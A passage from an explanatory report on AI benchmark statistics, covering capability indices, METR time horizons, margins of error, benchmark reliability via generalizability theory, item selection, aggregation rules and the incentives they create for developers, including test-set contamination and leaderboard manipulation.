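Real models have such differences, though they also have a lot in common. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, among 15 with enough shared models. The median for pairs from the same subject area differed by only 0.11 from the median for pairs from different areas. The benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the ECI itself, but this is weaker evidence because the ECI is calculated from all of them. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat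 their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several scored below their predictions on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. A single number summarizes general progress well, but it can mislead someone choosing a model for a particular job.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the benchmarks' estimated difficulties and slopes but recalculates each model's capability using only one subject's benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

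For time horizons, the differences between domains are much larger. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its mostly software-based suite. The time horizon from a suite that mixed the two would depend heavily on their proportions.

#### Wrong difficulties

An error in the estimated difficulty of items causes an error in fitted ability. In the example with 50 harder items, suppose the evaluator believed their difficulty was 1.5 instead of 2.23. The evaluator would then expect a model with ability 1.39 to solve about 24 of them. The model solved only 15, so its fitted ability would fall to 1.10, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that its first result had been too high.

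The ECI is most prone to such errors on new, very hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because few models have scored well on them. Faulty items cause a different error. If 10% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%. Fitting a curve that rises to 100% then counts the missing 10 points as a lack of capability.

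METR's difficulty estimates depend on how well the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) allows a curved relationship between the two rather than a straight line, using results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with human time. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, OpenAI found no correlation between models' success rates and the price paid for a task, which should roughly reflect the hours of work.

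The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include many whose lengths are overestimated, which would make the best models' horizons too long.

METR's sensitivity analysis shows how much these choices matter for Opus 4.6. The figure for a common slope is calculated from METR's noise-adjusted result.

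| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, all tasks | 12.0 hours |
| Same slope for every model | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

All of these estimates are inside METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns that its adjustment for noise is very uncertain. METR also considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. A reader could reasonably conclude that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of at least several hours, but not that 12 hours was a better estimate than 8.

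Errors in human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. If every human time were too long by a factor of 2, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

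This protection doesn't cover errors that grow with task length. If METR overestimated how long only the long tasks take, recent models would look too good and progress would look too fast. Most of the long tasks have no human timings to check against. The protection also doesn't cover the choice of tasks, because the January revision alone shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by 21%.

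A scale based on human time suits open-ended work least well. In one task from METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Someone could time a person on such a task, but the time taken wouldn't show how much of the difficulty lies in judging what is worth measuring.

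## How many items and groups a stable result needs

METR's uncertainty interval for a single time horizon can run from 5 to 66 hours. The margin of error on a plain pass rate is much easier to calculate. Suppose a model passes each item with probability $p$, and the items are independent draws from a larger population. One item's score is 1 or 0, so it has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent scores add up, so a total over $n$ items has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing the total by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard errors are the square roots:

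$$SE_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{np(1-p)} \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{average}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors on either side. The margins below are for $p$ = 50%, where the variance is largest.

| Items | Margin on the total | Margin on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±7 items | ±14 points |
| 500 | ±22 items | ±4.4 points |
| 5,000 | ±69 items | ±1.4 points |

A real lead grows in proportion to the number of items, while the luck in a total grows only with the square root of that number, because good and bad luck partly cancel. If one model is truly 5 points better than another, it should lead by 2.5 items out of 50 and by 250 out of 5,000. The margins of error on those leads are about 10 and 98 items if the two models' luck is independent, so only the longer test would reliably show which model is better.

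Halving the margin of error on an average score takes four times as many items. The margin is smaller for very good and very bad models. With 500 items and a pass rate of 90%, it is 2.6 points. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, because a model that passes every item would get a standard error of zero. The rule of three for rare failures is more useful there.

Repeated attempts remove only part of the error. If $x$ is the model's long-run success rate on an item and the evaluator makes $K$ attempts at each item, the standard error of the average is

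$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[x(1-x)]/K}{n}}$$

Suppose a model always passes a third of the items, always fails another third, and passes each of the rest half the time, much as GPT-5 does on METR's tasks of around two hours. With one attempt at each of 100 items, the standard error is 5.0 points. Unlimited attempts at the same items would reduce it to 4.1, while one attempt at each of 200 items would reduce it to 3.5.

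### Related items and paired comparisons

These margins are too narrow when items come in clusters, such as several questions about one text. To correct for this, an evaluator can add up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i-\bar{s})\Bigr)^2}$$

If a model tends to pass or fail a whole cluster, the deviations in that cluster have the same sign and the square of their sum is large. For example, suppose a test has 500 items in 100 clusters of five, and the pass rate is 50%. If the model passes or fails each cluster as a unit, every cluster contributes 2.5², or 6.25, and the standard error is 5 points, the same as for 100 independent items. With 500 independent items, it would be 2.2 points. For MGSM, which has 250 questions and 2,500 items, the margin at a 50% pass rate could be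 from 2.0 to 6.2 points, depending on how closely results agree across translations of the same question. The formula needs a fair number of clusters to work well because it estimates the error from the differences between them.

Comparing two models on the same items usually makes the margin on their difference narrower. Suppose Model A passes 300 of 500 items and Model B passes 280, a lead of 4 points. Treating the two pass rates as independent gives a margin of 6.1 points on the difference. But both models probably pass the easy items and fail the hard ones, and those items tell an evaluator nothing about which model is better. If $b$ is the number of items that only A passes and $c$ the number that only B passes, the standard error of the difference is

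$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2}$$

If A alone passes 40 items and B alone passes 20, the margin of error is 3.0 points, and chance would not easily explain A's 4-point lead. If the counts are 110 and 90, the lead is still 4 points but the margin of error is 5.5. An evaluator who has only the two pass rates can't distinguish these cases, which is another reason to publish results for each item.

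Pairing can also greatly reduce the number of items needed. To estimate the difference between two pass rates near 50% with a margin of error of 2 points, an evaluator needs about 4,800 items per model if the rates are independent. If both models answer the same items and disagree on 12% of them, about 1,150 items are enough.

### Different groups, different winners

More items reduce the effect of chance on each group's score, but a different choice of groups can still change which model wins. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) gave early evidence of this in *The Benchmark Lottery*. They averaged the scores of over 55 language models over different subsets of the eight groups in SuperGLUE. The 70 possible choices of four groups produced six different winners and almost 60 different lists of the top three.

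They found similar changes in other fields:

- On VTAB, which tests 32 image models on 19 groups in three categories, the categories disagreed about the best model. The rankings from single groups had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking. (Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.60 means that about 80% of pairs agreed.) Some single groups had negative correlations.
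- On Long Range Arena, which tests models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't come first in any of the five groups taken alone.
- On RL Unplugged, a suite for agents that learn from recorded data, rankings from single Atari games had an average correlation of about 0.49 with the overall ranking, though with only seven methods to rank.

The SuperGLUE counts somewhat overstate the problem. A ranking counts as new even if two models swap places over a difference of 0.1 points, and many of the 55 models were variants of the same design, so their scores may well have been close. Six winners could also mean that one model won 60 of the 70 times and five others won twice each.

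The experiment also leaves open why the winner changes. The models may have different strengths, or each group may have too few items to rank them accurately. More items would help only with the second problem. If $V_G$ is the variance of A's true lead over B from one group to another, and $V_I$ is the variance of the lead from one item to another within a group, then a suite with $G$ groups of $n$ items has

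$$SE_{\text{lead}} = \sqrt{\frac{V_G}{G}+\frac{V_I}{Gn}}$$

If the true lead varies between groups with a standard deviation of 6 points, a suite of four groups has a standard error of at least 3 points, however many items each group contains. With 16 groups, the minimum is 1.5 points. These minimums apply when the groups are a sample from a wider range of work. For somebody who cares only about the groups in the suite, variation between groups adds nothing to the standard error.

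### Dividing the variation among its sources

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. In October 2026, Hardy and colleagues applied it to 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project at Princeton University. They supplied 29,923 of the runs, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 items. All the main estimates are based on these runs. The other 13 benchmarks come from a collection called the Harbor Index, and the researchers used them mainly to check the results about combining benchmarks.

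Each run either passes or fails. Hardy and colleagues treat the log-odds of a pass, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, as a sum of effects. Some effects come from a single factor, such as an item's difficulty. Others are interactions between factors, such as a model doing unusually well with one scaffold. The table gives each effect's estimated share of the total variation.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
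| Difficulty of the benchmark | 29.9% |
| Difficulty of the item within its benchmark | 29.7% |
| Unexplained variation in single runs | 16.8% |
| Scaffolds doing better on particular items | 5.5% |
| Models doing better on particular items | 4.0% |
| General differences between scaffolds | 4.0% |
| General differences between models | 3.2% |
| Scaffolds doing better on particular benchmarks | 3.1% |
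| Model-scaffold pairs doing better on particular benchmarks | 1.6% |
| Models doing better on particular benchmarks | 1.5% |
| Models doing better with particular scaffolds | 0.8% |

General differences between models make up only 3.2% of the variation, but not all of the rest affects rankings. Difficulty shifts every model's log-odds equally, so it cancels when models take the same items with the same scaffold, which is also why paired comparisons work. Interactions that involve models don't cancel. The two between models and benchmarks together make up 3.1% of the variation, almost as much as the general differences. A ranking from one benchmark with one scaffold therefore reflects models' strengths specific to that benchmark nearly as much as their general ability, which helps to explain why the winners changed in Dehghani and colleagues' experiments.

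#### The reliability formula and its limit

For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with $n_i$ items and $n_a$ scaffolds, the reliability coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across items and scaffolds. The other terms are the variance from models doing better on particular items ($\sigma_{IM}^2$), from models doing better with particular scaffolds ($\sigma_{MA}^2$), and from single runs ($\sigma_e^2$). As the number of items grows without end, every term divided by $n_i$ goes to zero:

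$$\lim_{n_i \to \infty} E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

If a scaffold suits one model better than others, a longer test measures that advantage more precisely but doesn't remove it. When the goal is to rank fixed model-scaffold systems instead, the scaffold's effects are part of what the test should measure, so they move into the numerator, and the remaining errors all shrink as items are added.

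| Benchmark | Items | Fixed systems | Models | Models, unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
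| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

Adding unlimited similar items would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model rankings by at most 0.097, the gain for τ-bench Airline. The number of items is a poor guide to reliability across benchmarks. Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, has 300 items and the least reliable model ranking, while CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, has 45 items and the most reliable one.

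The published figures match the formula with one scaffold ($n_a$ = 1), so they apply to the common practice of ranking models with a single scaffold. By the same formula, a second scaffold would raise the limit from 0.67 to 0.80 on τ-bench Airline, and from 0.15 to 0.27 on Online-Mind2Web.

A benchmark with 50 items can rank fixed systems with a reliability of 0.993 even when the margin on each pass rate is about 14 points. This is partly because difficulty shared by the systems cancels when they are compared, and partly because reliability depends on the size of the error relative to the spread of the systems' scores. Suppose the standard error is 7 points. If the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliability is 400/(400 + 49), or 0.89. If the standard deviation is 3 points, reliability is 9/(9 + 49), or 0.16. HAL includes weak and strong models, so a high coefficient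 for all of them doesn't mean that the test can separate the best two. Hardy and colleagues found that the order of many neighbouring models was close to random.

The estimates for scaffolds are the weakest part of the analysis. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and some models ran with only one of them. USACO, a test of competitive programming, has two scaffolds and 13 models but only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so just one model ran with both. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would match. The coefficient for Online-Mind2Web was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The broad finding that rankings of systems are more reliable than rankings of models still seems safe, but the exact figures for single benchmarks seem unreliable.

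Scores can be unreliable even when the ranking is reliable. If new items are harder, every model's score can fall by 10 points without changing the models' order. This matters when a company or regulator compares a score with a fixed threshold. The coefficient for scores therefore treats item and scaffold difficulty shared by all models as error. It was lower than the coefficient for rankings on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero even with more items.

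#### Pooling benchmarks

For a ranking of models across different kinds of agent work, the benchmarks become groups in a larger suite. With $n_b$ benchmarks and $n_i$ items in each, the formula is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{BM}^2}{n_b} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{BMA}^2}{n_b n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_b n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_b n_i n_a}}$$

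The new terms are the variance from some models ($\sigma_{BM}^2$) and some model-scaffold pairs ($\sigma_{BMA}^2$) doing better on particular benchmarks. Spreading a fixed number of items over more benchmarks shrinks both terms and leaves $n_b n_i$ unchanged. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same total number of items over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

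A rough check gives similar numbers. On the log-odds scale, the estimated variances are about 0.61 for models in general, 0.13 for models with particular scaffolds, and 0.57 for the two benchmark terms combined. With one scaffold, one benchmark, and so many items that the last two terms vanish, reliability is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.13 + 0.57), or about 0.46. With nine benchmarks, the 0.57 shrinks to 0.06 and reliability is about 0.76.

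Pooling can also save money. Running everything in HAL costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 items per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of 0.71.

The 0.44 figure describes how well one benchmark ranks models for agent work in general, not for the benchmark's own subject. Someone who only needs a coding agent gains little from adding a customer service benchmark. The benchmarks also contribute unequally. When Hardy and colleagues removed CORE-Bench Hard and repeated the analysis, the ratio of signal to error fell below 2, which corresponds to a reliability below 0.67. Adding a benchmark that barely separates the models would help much less than the average figures suggest.

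### Rankings from a sample of the items

Hardy and colleagues also tested short versions of HAL directly. They drew the same number of items at random from each of the nine benchmarks, averaged the scores within each benchmark and then across benchmarks, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from all the items. They repeated this 500 times for each sample size.

| Items per benchmark | Mean rank correlation with full ranking | Same model in first place | Average change in a model's rank | Cost saved |
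|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.790 | 64% | 7.2 places | 94% |
| 10 | 0.891 | 76% | 5.1 places | 88% |
| 15 | 0.932 | 83% | 4.1 places | 82% |
| 20 | 0.954 | 91% | 3.3 places | 76% |
| 30 | 0.976 | 99% | 2.4 places | 63% |

With 15 items per benchmark, the correlation is 0.932, which is probably good enough to sort models into strong, middling and weak. It is less useful for choosing between two similar models, because models still move about four places on average and the leader changes in one sample out of six.

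These correlations overstate how well a short test would predict results on new items, because the short test is part of the full one. A sample of 30 items per benchmark includes 30 of the 33 items in AssistantBench and 30 of the 50 in τ-bench Airline, so the two rankings share much of their random error. The full ranking is also an imperfect standard, because only nine of the 54 models took every benchmark. A model's average therefore presumably depends on which benchmarks it took as well as how well it did, and every random sample lacks results for the same combinations of model and benchmark.

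Even perfect agreement would show only that the short suite gives the same result as the long one. If a grader rewarded long answers, a sample of the items would still accurately reproduce the ranking by length. Hardy and colleagues likewise warn that a benchmark can be reliable but invalid. To show that a ranking reflects useful ability, a researcher has to compare it with something outside the suite.

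They partly attempted this with four other agent benchmarks. Their estimates of general model ability had an average Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the rankings on those benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for plain HAL averages. Their estimates correlated better on all four, but each comparison had only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive. Because they compared their estimates only with other benchmarks, the result supports the claim that the ranking carries over to similar tests, but not that it predicts usefulness at work.

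### Choosing the items or groups to keep

When a suite is shortened, choosing items carefully may produce a more stable ranking than sampling them at random. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 language models from four families on 15 benchmarks and gave each item two scores. The first is higher for items that separate the models better. The second falls each time a smaller model passes the item and a larger model from the same family fails it. They kept the best 35% or so of the items and used Kendall's correlation to measure how well the resulting ranking agreed with the full one. They also measured stability, the average correlation between rankings from 100 repeated samples.

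| Items kept | Agreement with full ranking | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Random selection | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Items of medium difficulty | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| Items that most models pass | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Items chosen by both scores | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The gain in agreement over random selection is small, given that the random figure varied by ±0.04. The gain in stability is larger, but it is partly a result of how the method selects items. Deleting items on which small models beat large ones leaves items that more consistently rank larger models higher. With 11 models in four families, each item has ten such comparisons. By the published formula, the main version keeps an item only if the smaller model wins at most one of the ten, and the strictest version keeps it only if the smaller model wins none. The strictest version reached a perfect stability of 1.00, but its agreement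 with the full ranking fell to 0.87.

Some of the deleted items may be good. If a large model passes an item 70% of the time and a small one passes it 50% of the time, then in 15% of comparisons the small model will pass and the large one will fail by chance alone. Other items may reveal a real weakness in the large model, which a buyer would want to know about. The penalty is more useful for finding items that a person should check for errors.

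The selection also changes the scores. Qwen3-32B rose from 69.1% on the full benchmarks to 92.3% on the chosen items, while the smallest DeepSeek model fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. Qian and colleagues also tested the method by ranking three models they had not used to choose the items. These moved by two, one and zero places. That is encouraging, but all three were base versions of Qwen2.5, and the researchers had used the instruction-tuned versions to choose the items.

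#### Representative groups

Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Metritocracy*, choose whole groups and try to preserve how often each model ranks highly. Let $C(N,r,a)$ be the number of groups in the full suite $N$ that place model $a$ in the top $r$, and $C(K,r,a)$ the number in the smaller suite $K$. They call their first condition *positional representation*. For every model and every $r$, it requires

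$$C(K,r,a) \ge \left\lfloor \frac{C(N,r,a)}{g} \right\rfloor$$

where $g$ controls how detailed the representation is. If a suite has 100 groups, $g$ is 10, and a model comes first in 23 groups, then it must come first in at least two groups of the smaller suite. This prevents a short suite from leaving out a model's strengths, but it doesn't stop the suite from exaggerating them. A second condition, *positional proportionality*, limits errors in both directions. If $f_N$ is the share of groups in the full suite that place a model in the top $r$, and $f_K$ is the same share in the smaller suite, then for every model and every $r$ it requires

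$$|f_N - f_K| \le \epsilon$$

If a subset meets this condition, every model's average Borda score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within $\epsilon$ of its score on the full suite. On a long leaderboard, even a small $\epsilon$ can allow a large error in rank. With 67 models, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 allows a model's average rank to change by about three places.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that a proportional subset never needs more than $\ln(2m)/\epsilon^2$ groups, where $m$ is the number of models and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error quadruples this limit, just as halving a standard error takes four times as many items. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the full suite, so it is useful for huge suites, but it is too loose to help with ordinary ones. In their data, BIG-bench, a collection of language tests, has 141 groups and results for 120 models, so the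 limit is below 141 only when $\epsilon$ is about 0.2 or more.

Their algorithms do much better on real data than in this worst case. They compared their subsets with the 24 groups that the makers of BIG-bench selected for a shorter version, and with the seven of the original HELM's 34 groups that its developers kept in HELM Lite. In both cases they found smaller subsets that met each condition more strictly than the existing ones.

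These subsets represent the models already in the score matrix, and Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge having no guarantee for new models. They recommend choosing a new subset from time to time as models change. If the full suite has too many groups of one kind, a representative subset will too. The general version of their method lets an evaluator correct for this by requiring a minimum number of groups for each language, level of difficulty or subject.

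### Similar items, new groups or new conditions

An evaluator with money for more runs has to decide what to vary. Suppose a suite has three benchmarks with 50 items each and tests every model with one scaffold, for 150 runs per model. The table compares three ways of doubling the number of runs, using the pooled formula with Hardy and colleagues' estimates for the nine HAL benchmarks.

| Change | Runs per model | Reliability for ranking models |
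|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0.64 |
| 50 more items in each benchmark | 300 | 0.65 |
| Three more benchmarks of 50 items | 300 | 0.72 |
| A second scaffold on the same items | 300 | 0.73 |

More items help a lot when a test is very short. With five items per benchmark, reliability would be 0.51. Going from five to 50 items adds 0.13, but going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.01. The difference between the last two rows is too small to base a choice on, because the estimates for scaffolds are so uncertain. The table also counts only runs, but building a good new benchmark usually costs far more than running an existing one with another scaffold.

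New groups are the better choice when the result should cover more kinds of work, provided that they separate the models and aren't near-copies of existing groups. New conditions are better when the result should describe a model and not the setup around it. Only scaffolds vary in the table, but the same reasoning applies to prompts, time limits or grader models if they favour some models over others. A condition that raises or lowers all models' scores equally doesn't change the ranking, but it can change whether a model meets a fixed threshold.

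Comparing two finished products for one kind of work is simpler. The scaffold is part of each product, and groups from other fields would only dilute the comparison. The most useful addition is therefore more items from that kind of work, given to both products and scored in pairs. If 500 such items give a margin of error of 3 points on the difference, 2,000 would reduce it to about 1.5.

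## What each rule rewards in model developers

A developer who wants a better benchmark result has to decide which of a model's abilities to work on next. The best choice depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose the suite stays fixed at $m$ groups and the model scores $s_j$ on group $j$. The return to work on that group is the amount by which the overall result rises for each point gained there. For the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean $G$ and the harmonic mean $H$, the returns are

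$$\frac{1}{m} \qquad\qquad \frac{G}{m\,s_j} \qquad\qquad \frac{H^2}{m\,s_j^2}$$

Under the arithmetic mean, a point gained in any group raises the result by the same amount, so developers do best to work where points are easiest to gain. Under the other two means, a point raises the result more if it is gained in a weak group. If the result is the lowest group score, only gains in the weakest group raise it.

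The table uses a model from an earlier example, with scores of 0.9 in three groups and 0.3 in the fourth.

| Rule | Return in a group at 0.9 | Return in the group at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1.00 |

Suppose gaining a point in the weak group takes five times as much effort as gaining one in a strong group. The developer would then start with the strong groups under the arithmetic and geometric means, and with the weak group under the harmonic mean and the minimum. Each strong group can improve by only 0.1, so even under the arithmetic mean the developer would eventually have to work on the weak group.

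Under rank-based rules, a gain adds nothing until the model catches a rival. Under mean win rate with $N$ models and $m$ groups, catching one rival in one group adds $1/(m(N-1))$, whether that takes a tenth of a point or 30 points. Developers therefore benefit most from improving in a group where many rivals are just ahead. Under pairwise majority, a developer who wants to beat a particular rival benefits only from improving in groups where that rival leads.

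If the groups have unequal weights, a one-point gain in group $j$ raises the average by $W_j$ points instead of $1/m$. Weights that don't match users' needs therefore reward developers for improving the wrong mix of abilities. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which 13 benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than users do and, at different stages, too little weight to communication or safety. In the simulation, developers who follow the scores invest in a different mix of abilities than their customers need. This mismatch is built into the simulation, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure it in the real market.

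### More groups, smaller returns

A gain of 10 points in one group raises the average by 2.5 points in a suite of 4 groups, but by 0.25 points in a suite of 40. Work that improves every group by one point raises the average by one point in both suites. If both kinds of work take the same effort, developers raise their average more with the narrow work in suites of fewer than 10 groups and with the broad work in suites of more than 10.

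Expanding a suite from 4 groups to 40 reduces the reward for training for one group only if the new groups test different things. If 10 of the 40 groups are near-copies of each other, a developer who trains for one of them probably improves all 10. If all 10 scores rise by 10 points, the average rises by 2.5 points, as much as it would from a 10-point gain in one group of the smaller suite.

When group scores are added into a total, a gain in one group adds the same amount however many groups there are. But if one model leads another by an average of 5 points per group, its total lead grows with the number of groups, so a gain in one group becomes less likely to change the ranking, just as it does when scores are averaged. When the benchmark result is the minimum group score, adding groups doesn't dilute the benefit of improving the weakest group. But if the model does even worse on a new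 group, improving the previously weakest one no longer raises the result.

### Three ways to raise a score

A company can raise its score on a coding benchmark by making its model better at programming in general. It can also train the model on thousands of problems with the same format and grading as the benchmark, which Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) call "training on the test task" in *Leaderboard Incentives*. The benchmark's own problems and answers can also end up in the training data, deliberately or by accident, which they call "training on the test set". These three ways of raising a score should have different effects on the model's scores on other tests.

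| | Items in the suite | New items of the same type | Other work that needs the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Training for the type of test | Higher | Higher | Little change |
| Training on the test items | Higher | Little change | Little change |

Keeping a benchmark's items private helps protect it against training on those items, but not against training for the kind of task it tests. Chen and colleagues point out that this second kind of training is hard to detect and that benchmark rules often don't forbid it. It isn't necessarily dishonest, because a developer may simply want the model to be good at that kind of task.

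In practice, the boundaries of a "type" are unclear. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored about four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. But on held-out puzzles of the same genre, it statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. In one of those puzzles, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, which suggests that it had been trained on something similar. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be quite specific to that benchmark, though the tie could also mean that the held-out set had too few items to show a real difference.

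### How many groups a developer has to train on

Gordienko and colleagues studied the crudest of these methods, training on test data. They calculated the number of groups whose test data a developer would have to include to put a chosen model in first place. They assumed that the model's scores would rise on those groups and stay the same on the rest, and that other models' scores would not change. Each group counts once, however much the model's score on it rises.

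For rank-based rules, the developer's problem is mathematically the same as *shift bribery*, a form of election fraud. The groups are the voters and the models are the candidates. The briber can pay a voter a fixed price to move one candidate up the ballot without changing the order of the others, and looks for the cheapest set of voters whose changed ballots make that candidate win.

The problem is easy to solve for an average. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the leader's average and the chosen model's, and let $h_{(1)} \ge h_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the largest gains that training can produce in each group, sorted from largest to smallest. The developer needs the smallest $k$ for which

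$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_{(i)} \ge m\,\Delta$$

Suppose a suite has ten groups and the model's average score trails by 0.05. Its group scores must rise by a total of 10 × 0.05, or 0.5. If the two groups with the most headroom are 0.30 and 0.25 below the maximum score, raising both to the maximum adds 0.55, which is enough. If training closes only half of the headroom in each group, those two add 0.275 and the developer needs to improve at least four groups. With 20 groups and the same gap in averages, the required total would double to 1.0.

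#### What computational difficulty protects against

Gordienko and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest set of groups is *NP-hard* under the Borda count and mean win rate. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

This offers little protection in practice, because the proof concerns the worst case and real suites are small. With 24 groups there are about 17 million possible sets, and an ordinary computer can check them all. Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers for thousands of models with standard optimisation software. A developer also doesn't need the set that takes the least effort, since one that takes slightly more still puts the model first. The main obstacle is the number of groups the developer has to train on.

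#### The results on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard

They calculated this number for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU and for 4,507 models on the 24 groups of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), treating each model in turn as the one the developer wants to promote. The table shows the median number of groups and the share of models that could reach first place with five groups or fewer.

| Rule | MMLU, median of 57 | BBH, median of 24 | MMLU, five or fewer | BBH, five or fewer |
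|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 5% | 0.49% |

The figures for pairwise majority are about half of the groups because a model has to match each rival in at least half of them, and a typical model starts behind the leader in almost all of them. Mean win rate requires far more groups, because a leader that ranks near the top in every group has a very high win rate, and another model can equal it only by also ranking near the top in almost every group.

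The medians describe a middling model, but developers already close to first place probably have the strongest motive to cheat. For them, the advantage of mean win rate is less clear. The 5% figure for MMLU is one model out of 22, which must be the existing leader because it needs no training. On BBH, about 22 models could reach the top with five groups or fewer under mean win rate, compared with 15 under pairwise majority and 44 under the average. The uncertainty intervals for mean win rate and pairwise majority overlap, so these results don't show which of the two is safer near the top.

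The figures in the table assume that training on a group raises the model's score there to a perfect 1. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that this is generous to the developer, since leaked data may help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. The assumption also affects the comparison between rules, because every point up to 1 counts under an average, while points beyond the best rival's score add nothing under a rank-based rule. With more realistic gains, the differences between the rules could be larger or smaller.

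A developer can also improve a model's mean win rate without training it, by submitting extra models, because the result depends on which models are in the comparison. This may take less work than training on 22 groups. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested this kind of manipulation on a leaderboard built from people's votes between pairs of answers. Adding ten copies of whichever model helped most raised one target model by 15 places, though gains of one to seven places were more typical. Mean win rate is therefore a better defence when the maintainers choose the models than when anyone can submit them.

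### Competing for rank

Developers usually care about their place on a leaderboard as well as their score. Chen and colleagues analyse the consequences with a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player moves first and the others respond. The benchmark's designer first chooses how to evaluate the models. Each developer then chooses an amount $e$ of benchmark-specific training, at a cost $c(e)$. A developer's payoff is

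$$U = R_{\text{rank}} - c(e)$$

where $R_{\text{rank}}$ is the reward for the model's final place. The model's score depends on this training and on its underlying capability, which the developers know and the designer doesn't.

The analysis makes three main assumptions about scores:

- After the same amount of training, a more capable model scores higher.
- Each additional step of training helps less than the one before, and scores eventually level off.
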